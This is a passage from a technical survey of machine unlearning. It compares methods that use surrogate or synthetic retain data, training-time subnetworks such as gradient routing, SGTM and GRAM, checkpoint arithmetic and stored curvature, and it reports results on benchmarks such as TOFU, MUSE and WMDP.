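The inequality in the last step is exact, but its input is an estimate. Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier which inputs are common, so the generated inputs may not resemble the source data. The network in step 3 searches for the function that gives the largest value, and if it fails, the estimate tends to be too low. The developer then adds too little noise, and the certificate is wrong. Across eight settings with synthetic data and photographs of dogs, the average estimate of $\Delta$ was close to the reference value but fell below it in three. In one of these, the reference was 0.23 and the estimate was 0.21 ± 0.12.

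In most of their experiments, Basaran and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from an existing image network and removed a random 10 per cent of the training images. They divided the StanfordDogs photographs into source and surrogate parts with different mixes of breeds. The table shows the most uneven split.

| Model | Forget images, % | Retained images, % | Test images, % | $\Delta$ |
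|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.6 | 85.4 | 73.3 | – |
| Retrained | 75.6 | 87.7 | 73.7 | – |
| Unlearned with source data | 73.2 | 85.2 | 71.7 | 0.02 |
| Unlearned with surrogate data | 73.6 | 85.3 | 72.2 | 0.49 |

The error bound is about 25 times larger with the surrogate, but accuracy is within one percentage point. A surrogate from another source also worked. For a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, test accuracy after unlearning was 91.3 per cent with MNIST's own data and 91.1 per cent with USPS, a separate collection of digits.

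These results support the surrogate curvature but not the certificate. The experiments set $\delta = 1$, and every method satisfies the definition at that value because no probability is greater than 1. They also appear to set $\varepsilon$ to 5,000. For $\Delta = 0.49$, these settings give noise of about 0.00007 per weight, whereas $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ would give 2.4. The experiments also assumed $\alpha = 1.01$ and $\beta = 1$, although $\alpha$, the smallest curvature, cannot exceed $\beta$, the largest. The penalty on the weights guarantees an $\alpha$ of only about 0.01, which would limit the forget set to roughly 1 per cent of the data. Accuracy under a real certificate could therefore be much worse.

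The tests also provide little evidence about adjacent knowledge, because a random forget set has no particular neighbours. In one test, Basaran and colleagues did remove a whole class from CIFAR-10, using a linear approximation of a neural network. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.5 per cent with the surrogate and 93.2 per cent with the source data, but this average could hide damage to the class most similar to the removed one.

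### Images generated from a classifier

A developer with no suitable surrogate can try to recover one from the model. Researchers call this zero-shot unlearning, which usually means that the developer has only the trained model and the forget set. Chundawat and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with two methods for image classifiers. According to *Jellyfish* (2026), the simpler method creates noise that gives a high loss for the unwanted class and uses it to make the model forget that class. It then creates noise that gives a low loss for the other classes and trains the model on this noise, in place of the retain set, to repair the damage.

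Their other method, gated knowledge transfer, trains a new classifier to copy the old one. A generator network makes the training images, the old classifier's outputs serve as the targets, and a filter blocks information about the unwanted class. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, point out that both methods are slow, scale poorly and can only remove whole classes.

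Foster and colleagues propose a method, JiT, that needs no generated retain set. It adds random noise $\xi_j$ to a forget image $x$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\|f(x) - f(x+\xi_j)\|}{\|\xi_j\|},$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output. This is a form of Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how fast outputs can change as the input changes. If the outputs around an image are already flat, the classifier could probably have inferred its label from similar images, so JiT changes little. A typical black cat in a dataset with a million black cats is such a case. An unusual image near the boundary between two classes lies where the outputs change quickly, and flattening them moves the boundary towards it.

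JiT does not directly protect retained images, since a classifier that gave every image the same output would have zero loss. It relies on making small, local changes. When Foster and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class, they found no significant difference between the JiT model and a retrained one in how uncertain their predictions were on that class. This is weak evidence that the models match, because two models can be equally uncertain and still make different predictions.

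Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, are another source of stand-ins. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZS-PAG, which alters each forget image until the classifier assigns it to the class it originally ranked second. The method runs about 100 of these images per class through the network and records the inputs $r$ to each layer. A layer with weights $W$ computes $Wr$, so an update $\Delta W$ leaves its output unchanged if $\Delta W\,r = 0$. ZS-PAG therefore removes the part of each update that acts on the main directions of the recorded inputs. It also chooses new labels for the forget images so that training on them should lower the estimated loss on the stand-ins.

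Their experiments show how much earlier methods depend on retained data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, BadT was 17.8 percentage points less accurate on the retained classes when it removed one class without retained data. The gap grew to 74.5 points when it removed three classes. On CIFAR-10, ZS-PAG reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 64.0 to 1.4 per cent, while accuracy on the others rose from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the new labels, but removing a class also leaves the classifier fewer wrong classes to choose from.

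Because ZS-PAG uses second choices, its stand-ins fall mostly in the classes most easily confused with the forgotten one. If the forget set is cats, many stand-ins will probably be classed as dogs and few as lorries. The method should therefore cover adjacent classes better than distant ones, whereas generic data does the reverse, but average accuracy does not test this.

### Why these methods do not carry over to text

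A classifier has a short, known list of classes, so a method can generate an input for each one it needs to keep. No such list exists for the facts a language model has learned. An image that the classifier labels "dog" also exercises much of what it uses to recognise other dogs, but a question about one actor's first film does little to preserve the model's recall of when another actor's first film came out.

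The alterations are also harder to make in text than in images, because a pixel can change by any small amount but a sentence changes one whole token at a time. A developer could add noise to the token embeddings instead, but the result would not correspond to any text. A language model's second-choice token is also often just another plausible word. For example, changing June to August in a sentence about a birthday does not produce a fact the model should keep.

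One advantage of language models is that they can write their own data. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses text the model generates to make it forget broadly while keeping its knowledge of a chosen field, such as medicine. Forgetting was stronger with the model's own text than with passages from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. This suggests that generated text covers more of what the model knows, but the experiment used it as the forget set, so it doesn't show whether the text would work as a retain set.

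### GUARD: weighting the forget examples

Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, use retained or synthetic text to decide how strongly to unlearn each example. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on forget example $i$, and $\bar{g}_R$ the average gradient on the retain set. A small ascent step along $g_i$ raises the retained loss in proportion to

$$a_i = \bar{g}_R^{\top} g_i.$$

GUARD gives less weight to examples with a high $a_i$, using

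$$w_i = m\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-a_j/\tau}},$$

where $m$ is the number of forget examples and $\tau$ is 0.03 in the experiments. If two examples have scores of 0 and 0.03, their weights are 1.46 and 0.54. The average weight is always 1, so GUARD moves the unlearning effort between examples without reducing it overall. It computes the weights once, before unlearning, and can add them to most existing losses.

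The theory behind GUARD assumes that the average of the $a_i$ is positive. But if training has fully converged, the average retain gradient is a negative multiple of the average forget gradient, so the average of the $a_i$ cannot be positive. In that case, a developer could also use the multiple to compute the scores from the forget set alone. Fine-tuning usually stops before full convergence, so the assumption may still hold. Niu and colleagues also derive a condition under which GUARD should offer at least as good a trade-off as plain ascent. In random subsamples, this condition held 28 per cent of the time on TOFU and 40 per cent on MUSE Books.

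GPT-4 wrote the substitute data used to test GUARD without the real retain set, for about $40 in total. For TOFU, it invented 200 new authors with 20 questions each. For News, it wrote articles in the style of the BBC, and for Books, it wrote fantasy about schools of magic with no names from Harry Potter. The table gives scores on retained knowledge when the weights for NPO came from different data.

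| Data used for the weights | TOFU, overlap with correct answers | MUSE News questions | MUSE Books questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain NPO) | 78.5 | 37.2 | 24.3 |
| Synthetic | 86.1 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| 20% of the retain set | 87.2 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Full retain set | 89.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |

Synthetic text achieved 70 to 81 per cent of the gain from the full retain set, and a random fifth of the real data achieved 81 to 88 per cent. Scores on the forget sets hardly changed.

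However, the synthetic text replaced the retain set only when computing the weights. NPO still trained on all the real retained data in every row, so the experiment doesn't show that synthetic text can replace that data in the loss. Gradient ascent with GUARD has no retain term, and most of the damage remained despite the weights. Even weights computed from the real retain set raised word overlap on retained authors from 0.2 to only 22.4 out of 100, compared with 98.6 before unlearning.

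The Books result also suggests that the weights capture something more general than facts, such as style or the way fantasy stories are written. The retained knowledge in Books is about the world of Harry Potter, and the synthetic stories supplied most of the gain without containing any of it, so the useful part of their gradient must come from something other than those facts. GUARD can use this signal to identify forget examples that would do wide damage, while the real retain term protects the facts.

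### Proxy answers as a stopping signal

Gradient ascent needs to stop when the forget loss reaches that of a retrained model, but nobody knows that loss without retraining. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou et al., 2025) estimates it by having another language model answer each forget question as a model without the knowledge might. For a TOFU author who writes French literature, a model that had never seen the author answered "Alternate History", and GPT-4o's proxy answer was "Science Fiction".

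During unlearning, the method compares the model's loss on the real answer with its loss on the proxy. Once the real answer is less likely than the proxy, a penalty discourages further forgetting. The paper's printed algorithm reverses this condition, which would apply the penalty from the start. The experiments fit the description in the text, since the penalty stayed at zero throughout a run that removed 1 per cent of the authors. In a run that removed 5 per cent, the penalty rose at about the step where plain gradient difference began to damage retained knowledge.

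The full method, EGUP, also weights forget examples by comparing each one's embedding with the average embedding of the retain set. Like GUARD, it gives less weight to examples close to retained knowledge, though the paper's abstract describes the opposite. The algorithm recomputes the average embedding with the current weights at every step, which requires the retained texts themselves, although Liu and colleagues present the average as the only retained information that the gradient-ascent version needs.

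The proxies have a similar hidden requirement. The prompt that produces them includes example answers from a model that never saw the forget data. For TOFU, the model before fine-tuning can provide these answers. If the forget set comes from pretraining, such a model may not exist.

EGUP worked best when combined with a retain term. When NPO and descent on retained data removed 5 per cent of TOFU's authors from Llama-2-7B, adding EGUP raised overlap on retained authors from 0.57 to 0.79. A statistical test could also no longer distinguish the model's outputs on the forget set from a retrained model's, which it had done easily without EGUP. With gradient ascent and a forget set of 10 per cent, the model collapsed to zero overall utility with or without EGUP. Liu and colleagues say that EGUP with gradient ascent consistently beats gradient difference, which trains on the retain set, but its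 utility was higher in only three of their six TOFU settings.

On MUSE News, adding EGUP to gradient ascent raised the score on retained articles from 0 to 35.4. The score on the forget articles was 26.4, not far below the retrained model's 33.1. This performance is close to that of the best version of FLAT, which uses only the forget set. But adding EGUP to gradient difference lowered the score on retained articles from 22.4 to 0. A proxy answer contains no retained facts, so it can protect them only by stopping the update earlier, and these results show that it does not do so reliably.

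### Generic text and adjacent questions

Generic text such as Wikipedia is often enough to preserve general ability, as the K-FADE results suggest. Its effect on adjacent knowledge is much less predictable. When *RA$^2$* cut its retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, one measure of adjacent knowledge rose from 41.8 to 51.8 per cent and another fell from 56.3 to 48.4. Passages chosen without regard to the forget set may or may not use the weights that adjacent knowledge depends on.

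Retain data that covers a range of distances from the forget set seems to help more. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) introduces SUITE, a dataset with retain questions that range from the target itself to distant topics, plus others that share the target's words or sentence forms. SUITE's questions exposed widespread damage in models trained on an older dataset, LKF*. Those models had appeared to retain knowledge well on LKF*'s own benchmark, which tested retention on questions used in training. Training on SUITE instead improved every method except RMU, but the retain questions may not explain all of the improvement because the whole dataset changed.

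Much of this data need not come from the original corpus. The original model supplies the targets for a KL penalty, so a developer can write questions about nearby people or subjects without knowing the answers. Chang and Lee made their same-form questions in much this way, and training on them protected the model's performance on other questions of the same form. Synthetic text can therefore protect adjacent knowledge if its questions are about real facts that the model has already learned. GUARD's invented authors could not do this, even when included in the loss.

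A substitute retain set can cover only what the developer thinks to ask about, and training may not protect all of that. When Ko and colleagues tried to repair knowledge holes, training did not reliably protect even the adjacent questions they had added to the retain set.

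## What can be prepared or stored during training

A developer who will later lose the training data still has all of it during training. At that stage, the developer can confine a subject to a small part of the network and delete that part later, or keep records that make an unlearning update easier to compute.

### Deleting a dedicated subnetwork

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed controlling which weights each training example can change. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story containing a word such as "tree" or "forest", which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers and made chosen words in the forget set update mainly those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons, then trained the model briefly on retained stories to repair the damage.

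Gradient routing can be compared with data filtering, which trains a model from scratch without the examples labelled as forget data. If the labels are complete, filtering gives the retrained model, and it resisted relearning better than any other method in this test. When some forget stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also did worse on retained stories, and its performance on them fell further as it routed more data.

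Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned from the labelled stories about trees, they also help predict the unlabelled ones, which reduces the prediction errors on those stories. The rest of the network therefore learns less from them than it would under filtering, where an unlabelled story trains the whole network.

They also tried the method on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, labelling only 20 words such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed general ability more than the target. After 32 training steps on web text and up to 20 on two virology texts, the increases fell to 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on web text. Repairing the damage therefore required retained text, although general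 web text is easy to find.

### How SGTM compares with filtering

SGTM, the training method behind the Wybitul experiment, reduces the need for repair by switching off the subnetwork for some of the retained text during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used it in *Beyond Data Filtering* to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which leaves out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also leaves out medicine, chemistry and earth science.

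The table compares the training compute each method uses with what an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A value of 7 means that the ordinary model would need 7 per cent less.

| Method | Biology, % (higher is better) | Medicine, chemistry and earth science, % | General knowledge, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 95–96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

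The filters have negative costs for general knowledge because they spend the freed training steps on the remaining articles.

The weak filter leaves out exactly the forget set, so the model trained with it is the retrained model, apart from those extra steps. SGTM comes fairly close to that model on general knowledge but does much worse on adjacent subjects. Shilov and colleagues see an advantage in SGTM because articles on medicine contain biology that the weak filter lets through, and SGTM has the higher biology loss at any given loss on adjacent subjects. This suits a developer who wants to suppress biology, but SGTM removes too much for one who wants to match a retrained model.

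The model is already poor at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent. A company that wants to offer biology to some users, or to keep it until someone asks for its removal, would need a less strict version of the method. Shilov and colleagues tried a version that used a larger subnetwork and let biology text also update the embeddings and some shared weights. Its compute penalty on biology was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after.

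### Wrong labels and relearning

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. In one run with 64 million parameters, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leak was therefore about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text, compared with 100 per cent, by definition, under filtering. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced its strongest relative updates in the Spanish subnetwork, which supports the absorption explanation.

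A method that tolerates missing labels is useful because good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98 per cent of the hazardous text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer who filters with it loses that harmless text, and adjusting it to flag less text would miss more of the hazardous text. SGTM had a higher loss on retained English than filtering did under most combinations of labelling errors, so it is the better choice mainly when the labels miss some of the forget set.

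Shilov and colleagues then trained the Wikipedia models on an even mixture of biology and other text until their biology loss was back to the original model's:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the ordinary model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM is resistant partly because it is a slightly worse model overall. It took about as long to recover as a weak-filter model with the same general loss. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

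### Several subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject beside every feed-forward layer. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Switching off a module removes its subject, so one model with four modules can be run with 16 different combinations of subjects.

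GRAM, tested at 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, performed about the same as filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It produced the five versions in the comparison from one training run, while filtering needed five. GRAM also resisted relearning the removed subjects from about half a million tokens roughly as well as filtering did. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as size grew, although Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once.

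When half the training data had no label, the GRAM model's loss on removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. With filtering, the loss matched that of an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through. GRAM therefore removes more than filtering does when labels are missing, but a good deal of the model's knowledge of those subjects remains.

A simpler design trains the shared model on general text alone, then freezes it and trains a small adapter for each subject. It did nearly as well when the labels were complete, but no better than filtering when half of them were missing. The adapters also interfered with one another when several were active.

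All these methods require the developer to choose the subjects before training and label enough text about each. This is feasible for virology or cyberattacks, which a developer can name in advance, but not for a deletion request from someone the developer has never heard of. Roland and colleagues found that the separation held with 20 subjects in a small model trained on children's stories, but that is far fewer than one module per person would require. They also do not know whether the separation survives instruction tuning, and they accept that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap heavily. The preparation can help even if the developer never deletes the subnetwork, since Wybitul and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning of the confined subject then does less damage.

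### Unlearning from an earlier checkpoint

Developers routinely save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different stages of training, in case a run fails. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use them to estimate what the forget set did to a model. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), has three steps:

1. Take a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the model first saw the forget set.
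2. Fine-tune it on the forget set to get $\theta_1$. The difference $v_f = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ is the forget vector.
3. Subtract a multiple of this vector from the final weights $\theta$.

If retained data is available, fine-tuning the checkpoint on a sample of it gives a retain vector $v_r$, and the result is

$$\theta - \alpha v_f + \beta v_r.$$

Without retained data, $\beta$ is zero. The forget vector comes from ordinary training, which slows down by itself, so MSA avoids the runaway steps of gradient ascent. MSA can still subtract too much, because the forget vector includes everything that fine-tuning taught the checkpoint, such as a style of answering. A retain vector that included the same style would add it back.

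The clearest test without retained data used the RESTOR benchmark. RESTOR trains a model on false statements about well-known people and things, then tests whether unlearning restores the facts the model had learned before. The other methods used public web text as a retain set. The table gives accuracy on questions about those people and things.

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, % | OLMo-2-7B, % |
|---|---|---|
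| Never trained on the false statements | 64.8 | 49.8 |
| Before unlearning | 44.3 | 37.6 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before the false statements | 64.0 | 47.8 |
| MSA, earliest checkpoint tried | 59.4 | 45.7 |
| Same subtraction, with a vector from the final model | 44.5 | 38.5 |
| SatImp, the best other method | 49.2 | 40.3 |

MSA depends on using an earlier checkpoint, since a vector computed from the final model produced almost no unlearning. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the final model has already learned the forget set, so training it further on that data gives a poor estimate of the data's effect. However, the benchmark's questions cover only subjects in the false statements, so the results do not show whether MSA damaged anything else.

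On TOFU, where MSA did use retained data, a judge model rated 92 per cent of the Llama model's answers about retained authors acceptable after MSA, compared with 83 per cent after NPO and 99 per cent after RMU. Answers about forgotten authors matched the retrained model's 45 per cent of the time after MSA, 38 per cent after NPO and 12 per cent after RMU.

An older checkpoint can still work, within limits. For OLMo on TOFU, a checkpoint from several hundred billion tokens earlier did about as well as the last one before fine-tuning. With one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier, the share of acceptable answers about retained authors fell from 82 to 64 per cent. When the model had seen the forget set twice, checkpoints from between the two exposures worked less well than those from before the first. This could be a serious problem for facts repeated throughout a pretraining corpus, because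 only a very early checkpoint would predate them. The developer also needs a record of when the model saw each text.

At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes only 14 gigabytes. An older method, amnesiac unlearning, stores the update from every training step that might later need reversing. Storing the updates from 100,000 steps of the same model would take 1.4 petabytes.

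Choosing $\alpha$ still requires data beyond the examples to forget, even with a checkpoint. In the earlier least-squares example, the trained weight is 2 and the example to forget is $x = 1$, $y = 3$. Fine-tuning a checkpoint with $w = 0$ on that example gives a forget vector of 3. The retrained weight is 1 if the other training example had $x = 1$ and about 1.89 if it had $x = 3$, so the right $\alpha$ is 1/3 or about 0.04, respectively. The checkpoint and the forget vector are the same in both cases. Rezaei and colleagues chose $\alpha$ with held-out benchmark questions, including questions about retained authors in TOFU.

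### Adding a stored update again

Further training can undo unlearning even when the training text is unrelated to the forget set. McKinney and colleagues took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them for 200 steps, with eight texts per step. The models regained nearly all of the accuracy they had lost on WMDP's biology questions. For RMU and ELM, training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore the original score. K-FADE resisted this best, but it also failed when the training text was about biology.

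Repeating the whole procedure would require the retain set again. McKinney and colleagues instead saved the change that unlearning had made to the weights and added it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

Adding the saved update a second time lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even in models fine-tuned on part of the forget set. K-FADE's update worked considerably better than those of RMU and ELM, though it recovered only some of the original effect. The test measured hazardous knowledge, so it does not show how much other knowledge is lost when the update is added again. The saved update reflects the retain curvature of the original model, which becomes less accurate as fine-tuning changes the model.

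This suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its servers, because the company can add the update before anyone uses the fine-tuned model. It gives no protection once someone else has the weights.

### Storing the curvature instead of the data

A stored curvature matrix contains the information missing from the least-squares example. Suppose the developer kept one number, the sum of $x^2$ over all the training data, which is 2 in one case and 10 in the other. Subtracting the forget example's share leaves a retain curvature of 1 or 9. The gradient of half the squared error on the forget example is −1, so the Newton step gives $2 - 1/1 = 1$ or $2 - 1/9 \approx 1.89$, which is the correct retrained weight in each case.

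For a language model, the developer could store K-FADE's two factors for each layer, $A$ and $S$. Both are averages over tokens, so a developer who also records the number of tokens can later subtract a forget set's share, as AIM does with its stored matrix. The idea that these factors could replace deleted data in a language model is an inference, because McKinney and colleagues had the retain set throughout. They report that computing the curvature in advance makes later requests very fast, and that a developer can adjust the damping and step size without recomputing it.

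The K-FAC factors are large but manageable. In the layer used as an example earlier, they contain nearly four times as many numbers as the weights, and their total size grows roughly in proportion to model size.

A stored matrix describes the model only near the weights at which the developer computed it. It could be used for K-FADE's single step on TOFU, but not for its eight steps on WMDP, because each of those needed a new matrix and therefore the data. Successive deletion requests, and any fine-tuning between them, would raise the same problem.

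The matrix could replace only some uses of a retain set. A developer can use it to compute the update and to predict the average change in retained outputs, which helps in choosing a step size. But detecting a specific loss, such as the model no longer answering questions about mushrooms, would require keeping some test questions.

Stored statistics may also reveal something about the deleted data. An outsider who obtained the factor $A$ from before and after the removal of one text, along with the token counts, could compute the sum of $aa^\top$ over that text's tokens, where $a$ is the layer's input. For a single token, this determines $a$ except for its sign. An average over billions of tokens reveals much less about any one text, but it may still reveal something, which matters when a developer deletes data for privacy reasons.

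### Who can use each option

| Preparation | When the developer must act | What a later removal needs | Use by someone who receives the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated subnetwork | Before training | The location of the subnetwork, and perhaps some text for repair | Only if it is still there and the developer identifies it |
| Earlier checkpoint | Before the model sees the forget set | The forget set, and some data for choosing $\alpha$ | Only if the checkpoint is public |
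| Stored update | After the first unlearning | The fine-tuned weights | Only if the developer releases the update |
| Curvature matrix | Before deleting the data | The forget set | Only if the developer releases the matrix |

The original developer can use all four, but someone who receives only the final weights can use none of them, however good their own public data is. Some developers release records. For example, the OLMo and Pythia families of open models include checkpoints from throughout training. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own data also has a checkpoint from before that data, since it downloaded the original model. The Llama tests of MSA used this arrangement.

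Releasing records can also defeat their purpose, because anyone with an unlearned model and the update that produced it can subtract the update and recover the original. Checkpoints saved after the model saw the forget set still contain the knowledge, so a developer who has promised to delete it must deal with them too. For hazardous subjects, Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the modules before releasing the weights. Recipients then need no records, but they cannot choose what the developer removes.
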